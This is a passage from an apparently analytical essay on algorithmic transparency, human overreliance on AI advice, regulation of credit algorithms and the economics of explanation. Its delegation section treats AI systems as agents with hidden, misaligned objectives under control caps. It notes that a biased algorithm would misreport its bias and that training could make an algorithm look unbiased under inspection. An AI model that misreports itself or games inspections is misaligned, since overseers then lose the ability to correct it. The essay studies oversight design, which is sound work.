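- The second and third studies varied how hard the explanation was to understand. Easier explanations reduced overreliance more.
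- In the fourth, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer increased.
- The fifth, with 76 people, measured the monetary value that participants placed on explanations. They valued them more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

Each result is in the direction the theory predicts, and the fourth is particularly informative because only the reward changed. If overreliance were a fixed bias, paying people more shouldn't reduce it. But explanations are unusually useful for mazes, because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one, and people can tell for certain whether it reaches the exit. A doctor who checks an explanation of a cancer risk score can't be as certain that the score is right.

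The factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues resembled a maze in that workers could check a marked spot quickly, and the heatmap raised their catch rate. For the radiologists, deciding whether a marked spot was a lesion remained difficult, and their catch rate didn't rise. The theory accounts for both results, but only after the fact, since neither experiment measured the effort of checking.

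Explanations can also lead people to check less. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people and the algorithm were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the algorithm's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the algorithm was wrong, people did worse than they would have without its help. One task was reading comprehension, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

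Equal effort explains why the explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but not why acceptance went up. If an explanation doesn't change the effort any option takes, people's choices should stay the same. Something else must have changed, most likely how accurate people believed the algorithm to be. In the hypothetical example, someone who puts the effort of checking at 0.15 will stop checking if an articulate explanation raises her estimate of the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90%, whether or not the algorithm has improved.

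An organisation could try to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on such "cognitive forcing functions", which reduced overreliance but also made people accept fewer correct predictions. In signal detection terms, they seem to have lowered the threshold for overruling without making people better at recognising errors. Participants also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so asking staff which design they prefer could lead an organisation to choose the wrong one.

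### Newer evidence

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 address the same question, although they vary the explanation rather than the effort of using it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found the same pattern as Bansal and colleagues, and the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* left the catch rate roughly unchanged. Neither result suggests that a written explanation prompts people to check more carefully.

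The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is the main exception, since participants who saw a language model's explanations beat the algorithm. The cost-benefit theory would predict this if following a written argument takes less effort than solving the question. But Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on a similar task, so the quality of the argument may matter more than the effort it saves.

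Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky as evidence that an algorithm's predictions can lead people to put in less effort. In Chen and colleagues' model, advice can do harm only if people respond this way, but a drop in effort alone doesn't establish harm. That depends on whether the extra effort would have improved a decision. A radiologist who spends less time on scans that the algorithm has correctly cleared may be using her time well.

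Acceptance rates aren't enough to answer that question, just as they weren't enough to explain why the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer findings over time. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations log follow-up tests, record reviews and searches alongside the final decisions. A hospital that kept these logs before and after adding an explanation could see whether doctors made fewer inquiries afterwards, and in which cases those inquiries used to change the diagnosis.

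## Transparency when aims may differ

A radiologist and a screening algorithm may disagree about a mammogram, but both serve the goal of finding cancer. Other algorithms optimize an objective that the people relying on them don't share, or belong to someone whose objective differs from theirs. An insurer may suspect that a hospital's algorithm overstates the risk of heart attacks and so leads to unnecessary tests. A financial regulator may suspect that a bank's algorithm understates the risk of default and so lets the bank lend more. Transparency can help the insurer or regulator control the algorithm as well as catch its errors.

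Economists describe such relationships as between a *principal*, who sets the rules, and an *agent*, who knows more and acts. In the theory of delegation, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Bengt Holmström, the principal can't pay the agent to behave well. She can only limit which actions are allowed, and the agent then chooses the one that suits it best. For example, a tight spending limit on a company credit card prevents waste but also blocks some purchases that the company would have wanted.

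### Capping a biased algorithm

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper, apply this theory to AI systems that act on people's behalf. Training shapes these systems in ways that developers can't fully predict, so the principal is unsure what objective the agent has. (The "objective" can simply be shorthand for consistent behaviour.)

In one of their examples, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The algorithm observes θ and the principal doesn't. Her loss is the squared distance between θ and the action taken. The algorithm aims too high by b, its bias, so it chooses θ + b unless she stops it.

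Suppose θ is the number of tests a patient needs and an insurer caps the number ordered. The algorithm orders θ + b or the cap, whichever is lower. Patients who need few tests still get b too many. For patients who need many, the cap reduces the excess or leaves them with too few tests.

If the insurer knows the bias, b, the best cap is 1 − b for any bias up to 0.5. An algorithm with a bias of 0.1 gets a cap of 0.9. An algorithm with a bias of 0.5 gets a cap of 0.5, which it always reaches. Every patient then receives the same amount of testing, and the insurer would do equally well without the algorithm.

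If she knows only that the bias has mean b̄ and variance σ², the best cap is:

1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

This holds as long as no possible bias is greater than the cap. The formula comes from weighing the effects of raising the cap slightly, which changes testing only for patients the cap restricts. Some of them already get too many tests and would get more, while others get too few and would benefit. With a known bias, the harm and the benefit balance when b² equals (1 − cap)². With an unknown bias, the average of b², which is b̄² + σ², replaces b².

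Bergemann and colleagues prove that the insurer can't improve on a single cap by asking the algorithm about its bias and setting the cap accordingly. She would want to give the most biased algorithm the tightest cap, but that algorithm has the most to gain from a loose one, so she can't expect an honest answer. She needs her own evidence of the bias to tailor the cap.

### When less variation does harm

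Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a low variance of the bias. Without a cap, the expected loss is b̄² + σ², so variance always does harm. With the best cap, and with biases spread symmetrically around their mean, the effect of a little more variance on the expected loss is:

1 − √(b̄² + σ²) − 2b̄

This is the cap minus twice the mean bias. More variance raises the loss when the result is positive and lowers it when the result is negative.

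The sign can change because the cap limits the damage a very biased algorithm can do. A larger bias moves the action further from the target, but it also makes the action reach the cap more often, and once the action is at the cap, more bias has no effect. With a cap of 0.59, raising the bias from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the expected loss by 0.016, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.012. An equal chance of a bias of 0.3 or 0.5 therefore gives a lower expected loss than a certain bias of 0.4.

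With a mean bias of 0.31, more variation raises the expected loss until σ reaches about 0.22, then lowers it. If the bias takes one of two equally likely values, the formulas give an expected loss of 0.0564 with no variation, 0.0580 at σ = 0.22 and 0.0576 at σ = 0.27. A developer who reduced σ from 0.27 to 0.22 would therefore increase the loss, and would have to get σ below about 0.16 to bring the loss below its starting level. This is another case where the loss rises before it falls, although the losses here differ by less than 3%. The effect is stronger when the mean bias is larger. When the mean bias is above one third, more variance always lowers the loss, within the range where the formula for the cap holds.

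Lowering the average bias also makes it more valuable to lower the variance, and vice versa. When σ is 0.1, a small reduction in variance is worth nearly eight times as much with a mean bias of 0.1 as with a mean bias of 0.3. A better-aligned algorithm gets a looser cap, so its remaining unpredictability affects more decisions. A more predictable bias also makes it safer to loosen the cap. Without a cap, the value of improving one wouldn't depend on the other.

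The cap also affects which algorithm is worth building. Bergemann and colleagues use a hypothetical trade-off in which training that lowers average bias makes the remaining bias less predictable. A developer who can't cap the algorithm does best with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a σ of 0.11. With the best cap, the best choice is a mean of 0.28 and a σ of 0.20. An organisation that can restrict what its algorithm does can therefore accept less predictable bias in return for less bias on average.

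### Learning about the algorithm at hand

Bergemann and colleagues' formula compares different technologies with the same mean bias. Inspecting an algorithm leaves the technology as it is and tells the principal which bias she is dealing with, so it changes her estimate of the mean as well as the variance. The result is therefore not a warning against inspection, although Bergemann and colleagues encourage that reading when they suggest that behavioural tests and the study of an algorithm's internal workings promote interpretability in their sense.

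The table applies their formulas to two illustrative cases. In each, the algorithm is equally likely to have either of two biases, and the figures are expected losses under the best cap.

| Possible biases | A different algorithm that always has the average bias | Principal doesn't know which bias holds | Principal knows which bias holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

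Learning the bias helps in both cases, while switching to the algorithm with the average bias helps in the first and hurts in the second. If the bias is either 0.1 or 0.5 and the principal doesn't know which, she sets the cap at 0.64. If she learns that the bias is 0.1, she raises the cap to 0.9 and her loss falls from 0.021 to 0.009. If she learns that it is 0.5, she lowers the cap to 0.5 and her loss falls from 0.092 to 0.083. More than half of the benefit comes from giving the less biased algorithm more freedom.

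Learning the bias, like seeing any other signal, can't hurt a principal who is an ideal decision-maker, because she could always ignore it and keep the cap at 0.64. This assumes that inspecting the algorithm doesn't change it. If a developer expects an inspection and trains the algorithm to look unbiased, the evidence may mislead the principal into setting too loose a cap.

### Regulating a lender's algorithm

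A regulator with full access to a bank's algorithm may still find it too complex to understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to deal with this. The regulator can require the bank to use a simple formula with a few variables and control that formula completely, or she can allow any algorithm and regulate a simple summary of it.

The summary is a linear regression of the algorithm's scores on a few variables, and the lender has to match the coefficients the regulator sets. The researchers call this an explanation, although it describes the whole algorithm rather than a single output. In their model, the lender follows the regulator's wishes for the part of the score the summary captures, and its own wishes for the rest.

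Blattner and colleagues prove that regulating the summary is better for the regulator when a few variables leave less variance unexplained in her disagreement with the lender than in her own ideal scores. Suppose, for illustration, that her ideal scores have a variance of 100, of which five variables account for 60. The best simple formula then leaves a loss of 40. If the difference between her ideal scores and the lender's has a variance of 10, of which five variables account for 6, regulating the summary leaves a loss of only 4. Even no regulation, with a loss of 10, would be better than requiring a simple formula. Requiring a simple formula is the better choice only when the disagreement is large and complicated or when such a formula loses little.

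Requiring simplicity can also create a conflict that wasn't there before. A vendor may design a medical algorithm for a typical group of patients, while the hospital that buys it cares about its own patients, who are older. A flexible algorithm can give each kind of patient the best available prediction, which suits both sides. A simple formula has to sacrifice accuracy for some patients to improve it for others, and the vendor and the hospital would make that choice differently. (The argument assumes plentiful data. With little data, even a flexible algorithm has to favour some patients.)

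**Choosing what to summarise.** Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should choose a summary based on the variables that best explain her disagreement with the lender. Many explanation tools are instead designed to capture as much as possible of an algorithm's overall behaviour. For example, having a home-equity line of credit might predict repayment in good times but default in a recession. A regulator who worries about recessions would want the algorithm to count it against the borrower. A summary that covers only past defaults doesn't let her correct how the algorithm treats credit lines, even if past defaults explain more of the score. If she is worried about a gap in scores between racial groups, the best variables are those that predict a person's group.

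The researchers tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex algorithm used 518 variables to predict repayment, while the summaries and the simple formula used five. In the simulation, the lender wanted accurate predictions, and the regulator also wanted a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. The approval gap below is the difference in approval rates between the two groups when the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

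| Arrangement | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex algorithm, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex algorithm, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex algorithm, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple formula, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary removed the approval gap and increased prediction error by 10%. The simple formula left a one-point gap and increased error by 22%. However, the targeted summary's lack of a gap depends on the 85% threshold. The groups' average predicted repayment chances still differed by 4.0 points with the targeted summary, slightly more than the 3.5 points with the simple formula. A lender with a different threshold could therefore still have an approval gap.

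Targeting made less difference when the regulator was concerned about a recession. The general summary reduced prediction error in the recession from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted one reduced it to 0.1555. Both errors were well below the simple formula's 0.1752. The recession was artificial, since the researchers assumed that a group of rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones.

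The simulated lender also had no incentive to evade the rule. A real lender that profited from the disparity could look for variables outside the summary that would reproduce it. Blattner and colleagues cite work showing that simple explanations can fail to reveal such differences between algorithms. A regulator would therefore need to check actual approvals as well as the summary.

### When the people being scored respond

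Publishing an algorithm also informs the people it scores, and they may change their behaviour. The company behind the FICO credit score keeps its exact formula secret to make the score harder to game. The usual argument for the value of information fails here because other people respond to the disclosure.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can still gain from publishing its algorithm, even if everyone games it. In the paper's model, the firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire talented applicants, but it can't observe talent. Its algorithm relies on two features. The first is education, which makes people more productive and takes talented applicants less effort to acquire. The second, such as wearing glasses, predicts talent but doesn't affect productivity, and anyone can acquire it with almost no effort. While the algorithm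 is secret, applicants don't know to fake this second feature. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone fakes it, and it no longer predicts talent.

Suppose that half of 100 applicants are talented and the wage is 10. Talented workers produce 15, the others produce nothing, and education raises either type's output by 4. Among talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others. Getting an education costs a talented applicant the equivalent of 6.

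| | Secret algorithm | Published, education costs the others 12 | Published, education costs the others 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets an education | Nobody | The talented | Everyone |
| Who gets hired | 40 talented, 10 others | 50 talented | All 100 |
| Firm's profit | 100 | 450 | 150 |
| Applicants' wages minus education costs | 500 | 200 | 250 |

While the algorithm is secret, talented applicants have little reason to study, because most of them get hired for wearing glasses. Publishing the algorithm removes that advantage. If education costs the others more than the wage, only the talented study, and the firm can identify them perfectly. If it costs the others less than the wage, they study too, so the firm can no longer tell the groups apart, but everyone it hires is more productive. The firm then gains only if education adds more than 3.5 to productivity.

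Publishing backfires when education costs even talented applicants more than the wage. Nobody studies, so the firm has no useful information left and hires nobody. It also backfires when education is so cheap that everyone would have studied anyway, because the firm loses a useful predictor and gets nothing in return.

In the table, applicants lose from publication, and in the last column they lose 250 while the firm gains only 50. Wang and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation may not benefit the people it is meant to protect. Both sides can gain when education has a moderate cost for everyone and raises productivity enough. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the cost must be between 2 and 8 for both groups and the productivity gain must be more than 5.

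When a firm's secret feature predicts talent well, talented applicants have less reason to study. Wang and colleagues find that the better the feature predicts talent, the wider the range of education costs at which publishing it can benefit the firm. But when publication leads both groups to study, a better predictor also means that education has to add more to productivity to make up for what the firm loses by publishing.

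The firm gains because it stops using the secret feature. It could get the same result without publishing the algorithm if applicants believed its promise to ignore the feature. But they would have reason to doubt that promise, since the firm would be tempted to use the feature once they had made their choices about education. Publishing makes the promise credible by making the feature useless to the firm. The model has not been tested against data, and its result depends on the firm having a feature like education, which people can improve and which makes them better workers. If every feature is like glasses, publishing the algorithm only helps people game it.

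### Opacity that serves the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the public as the principal and the agencies and firms that use algorithms as its agents. These agents decide how much effort to put into accuracy and which errors to tolerate, and outsiders can rarely observe those choices. The agents also have reason to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure, which exposes them to criticism, competition and lawsuits.

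According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: (1) the algorithm's criteria are imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about, (2) the disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change, (3) the change is worth the effort, and (4) it improves their score without making them more deserving. The glasses in the hiring example meet all four conditions. Education fails the fourth, and a person's age or past convictions fail the second. People can't game an algorithm's training data or objective by changing their own characteristics, so the risk of gaming is little reason to keep these secret.

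Decision-makers also defend opacity by saying that their algorithm is too complex for anyone to understand. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the decision-maker chose that algorithm. A simpler one often performs nearly as well, and decision-makers can disclose the objective, data and error rates of even a complex one. A firm might therefore choose an opaque algorithm partly because it provides an excuse not to disclose more. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often firms do so.

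The credit results of Blattner and colleagues complicate the argument, because the complex algorithm they studied was better for both the lender and the regulator. A lender that says it needs a complex algorithm may be telling the truth and still be glad that complexity makes the algorithm harder to inspect. The regulator doesn't have to work out the lender's motives, because she can allow the complexity and choose for herself which variables the summary must include. If the lender chooses, it can pick a summary that accurately describes most of the algorithm's behaviour but omits the part she is worried about.

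Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates to decide where to look, since an organisation can publish them without helping anyone game or copy the algorithm. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or if one type of error is much more common than the other, the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. An uneven pattern can arise in good faith. A hospital that considers a missed cancer far worse than a false alarm should have many more false alarms, and it would have to say so. Details that people could exploit would go to an auditor instead of the public. For example, a bank could show a regulator how its algorithm uses each variable without telling applicants which ones are easy to fake.

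## How much transparency to build, and where

Transparency takes engineering work and users' time. It can also make the algorithm less accurate, which is the most disputed of these drawbacks. Users' time is the easiest to measure. If a hospital reads 100,000 mammograms a year and each explanation takes a minute, its radiologists spend about 1,700 hours on explanations. Explanations can also save time, as the boxes did in the eye study by Djoumessi and colleagues. The amount of engineering work depends on the type of transparency. An organisation needs little more than a good test set to state an algorithm's error rates, but the highlights designed by Guo, Wu and colleagues also require a collection of unaided human judgements.

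### The price in accuracy

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) break an algorithm into steps that a person can understand one at a time. Each step adds one split to a decision tree or changes one coefficient in a linear formula. They use these steps to measure the price of interpretability, which is the extra prediction error from limiting the algorithm to a form people can follow.

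In one of their examples, they predict average test scores at Californian schools. They start with a formula that uses only the share of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches, and improve it in four steps.

| Step | Variation in scores left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Starting formula | 12.2% |
| 1. Add average income in the district | 12.2% |
| 2. Adjust the coefficient for subsidised lunches | 11.7% |
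| 3. Add the share of pupils learning English | 9.9% |
| 4. Add spending per pupil | 9.7% |
| Best possible formula | 9.5% |

Stopping after four steps lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. Stopping after two lowers it by 2.2 points, so most of the loss comes from leaving out the third step. The first step brings no visible gain, but it prepares for the later ones.

The number of steps is a crude measure of interpretability, because some steps are harder to understand than others. In an invented example, the best formula for a child's age adds 2.12 times height and subtracts 0.94 times weight. If a reader starts with height, the error falls from 2.04 to 1.13 and then to 0.25. If she starts with weight, the error first rises to 4.74, because the formula so far implies that heavier children are younger. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also penalise an algorithm for the errors of its intermediate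 formulas. On this measure, the curve of the best trade-offs has gaps, so an organisation can't always give up a little accuracy for a little more interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the resulting formulas or made better decisions with them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports her argument that simple algorithms can be as accurate as deep neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, diagnoses and test results. She adds that interpretability may even raise accuracy, because developers who understand an algorithm can process the data better in the next version.

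A dataset often allows many different algorithms with nearly the same accuracy, which supports her view. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The more such algorithms there are, the better the chance that one of them is simple. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of two decision trees that sort 50 irises into two species. Each tree has three splits and misclassifies two flowers, but one is easier to follow because its first split already separates the species well. An organisation could choose that tree without losing accuracy.

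The measured loss of accuracy from using a transparent algorithm varies. In the 2025 eye study, the transparent network was only 0.8 points less accurate than the opaque one, even though it worked with images, where simple algorithms should be at the greatest disadvantage. But in the credit data of Blattner and colleagues, which are tabular, a five-variable formula had 22% more prediction error than the algorithm with 518 variables. Some of that increase came from the regulator's effort to narrow the gap between groups, and a formula with 20 variables might have lost much less accuracy. Rudin's claim is a good reason to build a simple algorithm and measure the loss, but an organisation shouldn't assume the loss will be zero.

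### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose an organisation replaces an opaque algorithm with a transparent one whose error rate is higher by x. The opaque algorithm has error rate p, and people work with it at catch rate d and false override rate f. With the transparent algorithm, these rates are d′ and f′. By the formula for team error, both teams make equally many errors when:

(p + x)(1 − d′) + (1 − p − x)f′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

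Solving for x gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting when all errors cost the same:

x = [pΔd − (1 − p)Δf] / (1 − d′ − f′)

The numerator is the value of transparency if the algorithm's accuracy stayed the same. The denominator is the number of team errors that each additional algorithm error causes. The denominator is below 1 because people catch some of these algorithm errors, and because they can't wrongly overrule an output that is already wrong.

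The explanation that raises the catch rate from 0.30 to 0.50 also raises the false override rate from 0.02 to 0.04. If the opaque algorithm errs 20% of the time, the numerator is 0.024 and the denominator is 0.46. This makes x about 0.052, so the organisation could accept a transparent algorithm that errs up to 25.2% of the time. If the opaque algorithm errs 5% of the time, x is about −0.02, and the transparent algorithm would need an error rate of about 3% to break even.

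The formula assumes that d′ and f′ stay the same as the algorithm gets worse, which is reasonable only for small changes. In the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues, workers with heatmaps caught 96.9% of the algorithm's errors. If they still caught that share when the algorithm was wrong every time, the team's error rate would be only 3.1%, lower than the 6.7% error rate of workers without heatmaps. The formula therefore implies that the factory could give up all of the algorithm's accuracy, which is absurd.

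When some errors are worse than others, the kind of error the simpler algorithm adds also matters. In cancer screening, an extra percentage point of false alarms may be tolerable even if an extra point of missed cancers is not.

### Accuracy and interpretability in medical ethics

The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler algorithms a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits offset the risk to patients.

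Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily lead to better care, because doctors may misinterpret its outputs or refuse to use it. Accuracy may also matter less for some purposes. In an earlier study they cite, some pathologists wanted an algorithm only to point out suspicious regions, which they would judge themselves. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy can itself be a lethal prejudice.

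A hypothetical example illustrates their argument about refusal. Suppose a hospital's doctors err in 20% of cases when working alone, 12% with an opaque algorithm and 14% with a less accurate transparent one. If 60% of doctors would use the opaque algorithm and 90% the transparent one, average error is 15.2% with the first and 14.6% with the second. The hospital should then buy the transparent algorithm, even if the doctors' reluctance to use the opaque one is irrational. But if it could persuade 70% of doctors to use the opaque algorithm, average error would fall to 14.4%. Involving respected colleagues in its development might achieve this, as it may have at the fashion company that DeStefano and colleagues studied.

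That company's employees rejected the interpretable algorithm's advice more often. This is also a counterexample to a claim that Hatherley and colleagues take from earlier research, that people are more likely to reject good advice when the algorithm seems opaque.

Hatherley and colleagues doubt that a hospital can avoid the dilemma by adding explanations to its most accurate opaque algorithm, because such explanations only approximate what the algorithm does and are often incomplete. An explanation can also describe why the algorithm reached an output without giving the doctor a good reason to accept it.

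Measurement can resolve much of this dispute, using the break-even formula. If a hospital finds that it could give up five points of accuracy and still break even, and the transparent algorithm loses only one, it has the kind of assurance London asks for. If the break-even figure is negative, his objection holds even when the transparent algorithm is as accurate as the opaque one.

### Partial transparency

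An organisation can also decide how much transparency to build. Let ζ be the amount, from 0 for none to 1 for the most it could provide. Suppose the benefit is Bζ^b and the cost is Cζ^a, so that B and C are the benefit and cost of full transparency. The marginal benefit equals the marginal cost at:

ζ* = (bB / aC)^(1/(a − b))

If a is greater than b, the marginal benefit of transparency is higher than its marginal cost below ζ* and lower above it, so the organisation should build ζ*, or full transparency if ζ* is above 1. If b is greater than a, the net benefit falls until ζ* and rises after it, so the organisation should build either full transparency or none. Full transparency is then worthwhile only if B is greater than C.

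The table gives the net benefit for B = 100, C = 80 and a cost that rises in proportion to ζ (a = 1).

| Amount of transparency | Diminishing returns (b = ½) | Increasing returns (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 30 | −14 |
| 0.5 | 31 | −15 |
| 0.75 | 27 | −4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

With diminishing returns, the best amount of transparency is 0.39, which gives a net benefit of 31. With increasing returns, full transparency is best, and half-built transparency is worse than none. If C rises to 120, the best amount falls from 0.39 to 0.17 with diminishing returns, and from 1 to 0 with increasing returns.

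Transparency has no natural unit, so the shape of the benefit curve means little on its own. If we replaced each amount of transparency with its square root, so that 0.25 became 0.5, the benefit in the first case would become a straight line. It would also double the exponent of the cost, so b would still be less than a. A practical solution is to measure transparency by the money spent on it, which sets a to 1. The same calculation works if B is a reduction in tail risk instead of expected loss.

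Even when returns diminish, start-up costs can make a small amount of transparency not worth building. If the organisation has to spend 35 before it can provide any transparency, the best result in the first case becomes a loss of 4, so it should build none.

### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Information can't harm an ideal decision-maker, so if it is useful at all under these conditions, its value must have increasing returns over some range.

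*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for the result and extends it beyond the original case of finitely many states and signals. The probability of each signal in each state must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The best action must also change continuously, so that with almost no information the person does nearly the same thing whatever signal she sees.

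A little information makes some signals more likely in a given state and others less likely, and these changes add up to zero. If the person would take the same action after every signal, these changes don't affect her expected payoff. She can adjust her action slightly in response to a signal, but her original action was already the best one under her prior. If her expected payoff varies smoothly with her action, a small move away from that best action hardly changes it.

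Suppose a doctor estimates the chance that a patient has a disease, half of patients have it, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. A signal that is right with probability ½ + θ lowers her expected loss by θ². A signal that is right 51% of the time lowers it by 0.0001. One that is right 60% of the time has ten times the edge over a coin flip and lowers it by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

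When a doctor chooses between two actions, even a sizeable amount of information can be worthless. In the earlier recall example, a woman had a 10% chance of cancer, and recall was worthwhile only above one in six. Suppose an explanation is equally likely to raise or lower her chance by the same number of percentage points. It has no value unless the change is more than 6.7 points, the increase needed to justify recall. A change of 8 points is worth 0.8 and a change of 10 points is worth 2, on a scale where a missed cancer is a loss of 100.

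*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that the result has exceptions, which depend on both the decision and the information. A *confident* person would take the same action after any small change in her beliefs. An *undecided* person is indifferent between two actions, and a *flexible* person adjusts her action smoothly as her beliefs change. The table gives the marginal value of the first moment of observing two kinds of evidence.

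| Decision-maker | Steady but noisy evidence | Rare, informative events |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Zero | Positive if one event can change the decision, otherwise zero |
| Undecided | Infinite | Positive |
| Flexible | Positive | Positive |

"Infinite" means that the value initially rises faster than in proportion to the observation time, and the total can still be small.

Explanations can be useful from the start, even to a confident doctor, if most are unremarkable but a few expose a glaring fault, as when a heatmap peaks on a label in the corner of an X-ray. If explanations instead slightly change her trust in every output, they have no value to her until the changes are large enough to alter a decision.

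The type of information alone can also guarantee that its marginal value starts at zero, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a sufficient condition for this. In essence, the average change in beliefs must at first be negligible relative to the amount of information.

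Chade and Schlee discuss models that avoid the problem by measuring information as the number of independent, normally distributed observations. The first observations then spread beliefs out quickly enough to have a positive marginal value. But Chade and Schlee also construct a case with such observations in which the value of information has increasing returns throughout, and they conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a general model. With increasing returns, demand for information can jump as its price changes, like the switch from full transparency to none in the numerical example.

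Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming the decision-maker gets the most useful information of any given amount. He measures the amount by the average change in beliefs, for example as a fall in entropy. The value of information then never has increasing returns, and even the first small amount has positive marginal value.

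In the recall example, an explanation that moves a 10% chance of cancer to 5% or 15% reduces entropy by about as much as learning for certain whether one woman in 22 has cancer. Yet the explanation is worth nothing, while learning the truth would be worth 10 for that one woman, or about 0.45 averaged over everyone. Settling a few cases is therefore better than giving slightly more information about every case. However, an explanation can rarely reveal the truth about a patient, and engineering costs don't rise in line with the reduction in entropy.

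Whitmeyer also considers information that arrives in its least useful form. When there are finitely many actions to choose from, a small amount of such information is worthless from almost any starting belief. A contract that specifies only how many explanations to provide could produce this outcome, because the supplier can meet it with whichever ones are cheapest to produce.

All these results concern ideal decision-makers. For people, for whom attention takes effort, the first increase in transparency can make decisions worse before further increases make them better, as in the examples by Chen and colleagues.

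### Dividing a budget

The curvature of the benefit also determines how to divide spending. Suppose a hospital has one unit to spend on two identical algorithms. If the benefit from each is √ζ, spending half a unit on each yields a total benefit of 1.41, while spending everything on one yields 1. If the benefit is ζ², an even split yields 0.5, while spending everything on one still yields 1.

Whether to concentrate spending on one algorithm or split it between two can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose transparency has no benefit until spending on an algorithm, ζ, reaches 0.4, and a benefit of √(ζ − 0.4) after that. With one unit to spend, concentrating it yields a total benefit of 0.77 and splitting it evenly yields 0.63. With two units, concentrating yields 1.26 and splitting evenly yields 1.55. A hospital with this kind of benefit should start with one algorithm and add the second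 once it can afford to fund both well above the threshold.

**Explaining only some cases.** The same reasoning applies to the cases a single algorithm handles. Suppose the algorithm errs on 2% of 900 routine cases and 30% of 100 uncertain ones, and the explanation again raises the catch rate by 0.20 and the false override rate by 0.02.

| Cases explained | Change in team errors |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 9.4 more |
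| The 900 routine cases | 14.0 more |
| The 100 uncertain cases | 4.6 fewer |

Explaining every output does harm because most outputs are already correct. Explaining only the uncertain cases reduces errors and takes a tenth of the reading time. If errors are especially serious in some groups of cases, the organisation can multiply each group's change in errors by the seriousness of an error in that group. This gives explanations more value where they reduce errors, but can't make them beneficial where they increase errors.

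Selective explanation depends on knowing which cases are uncertain. If the algorithm errs on only 10% of the 100 cases marked as uncertain, explaining them all prevents just 0.2 errors. Behzad and colleagues' method for predicting an algorithm's errors was right 66% of the time, so the wrong cases could realistically be marked. Staff may also assume that an output without an explanation is safe and check it less carefully than before.

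### Explaining, automating or leaving it to people

For each group of cases, the organisation can also leave the decision to the person or the algorithm alone. Suppose a person working alone errs 20% of the time. With an opaque algorithm, d is 0.30 and f is 0.02, and an explanation raises d to 0.50 and f to 0.04. If all errors are equally serious, the best arrangement depends on the algorithm's error rate in that group.

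| Algorithm's error rate | Arrangement with the fewest errors |
|---|---|
| Below 6.3% | Algorithm alone |
| 6.3% to 9.1% | Person with the opaque algorithm |
| 9.1% to 34.8% | Person with the explanation |
| Above 34.8% | Person alone |

Explanations are best when the algorithm's error rate is in a middle range, low enough for the algorithm to be useful but high enough to make extra checking worthwhile. If the time spent reading each explanation counts as 0.01 of an error, the lower end of that range rises from 9.1% to 13.6%.

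These boundaries assume that people perform equally well on every group of cases. But cases that are hard for the algorithm are often hard for people too, so an organisation should measure all four error rates within each group. The MASAI trial used a milder form of this allocation, in which the algorithm's risk score determined only how many people read each case.

### Running a pilot

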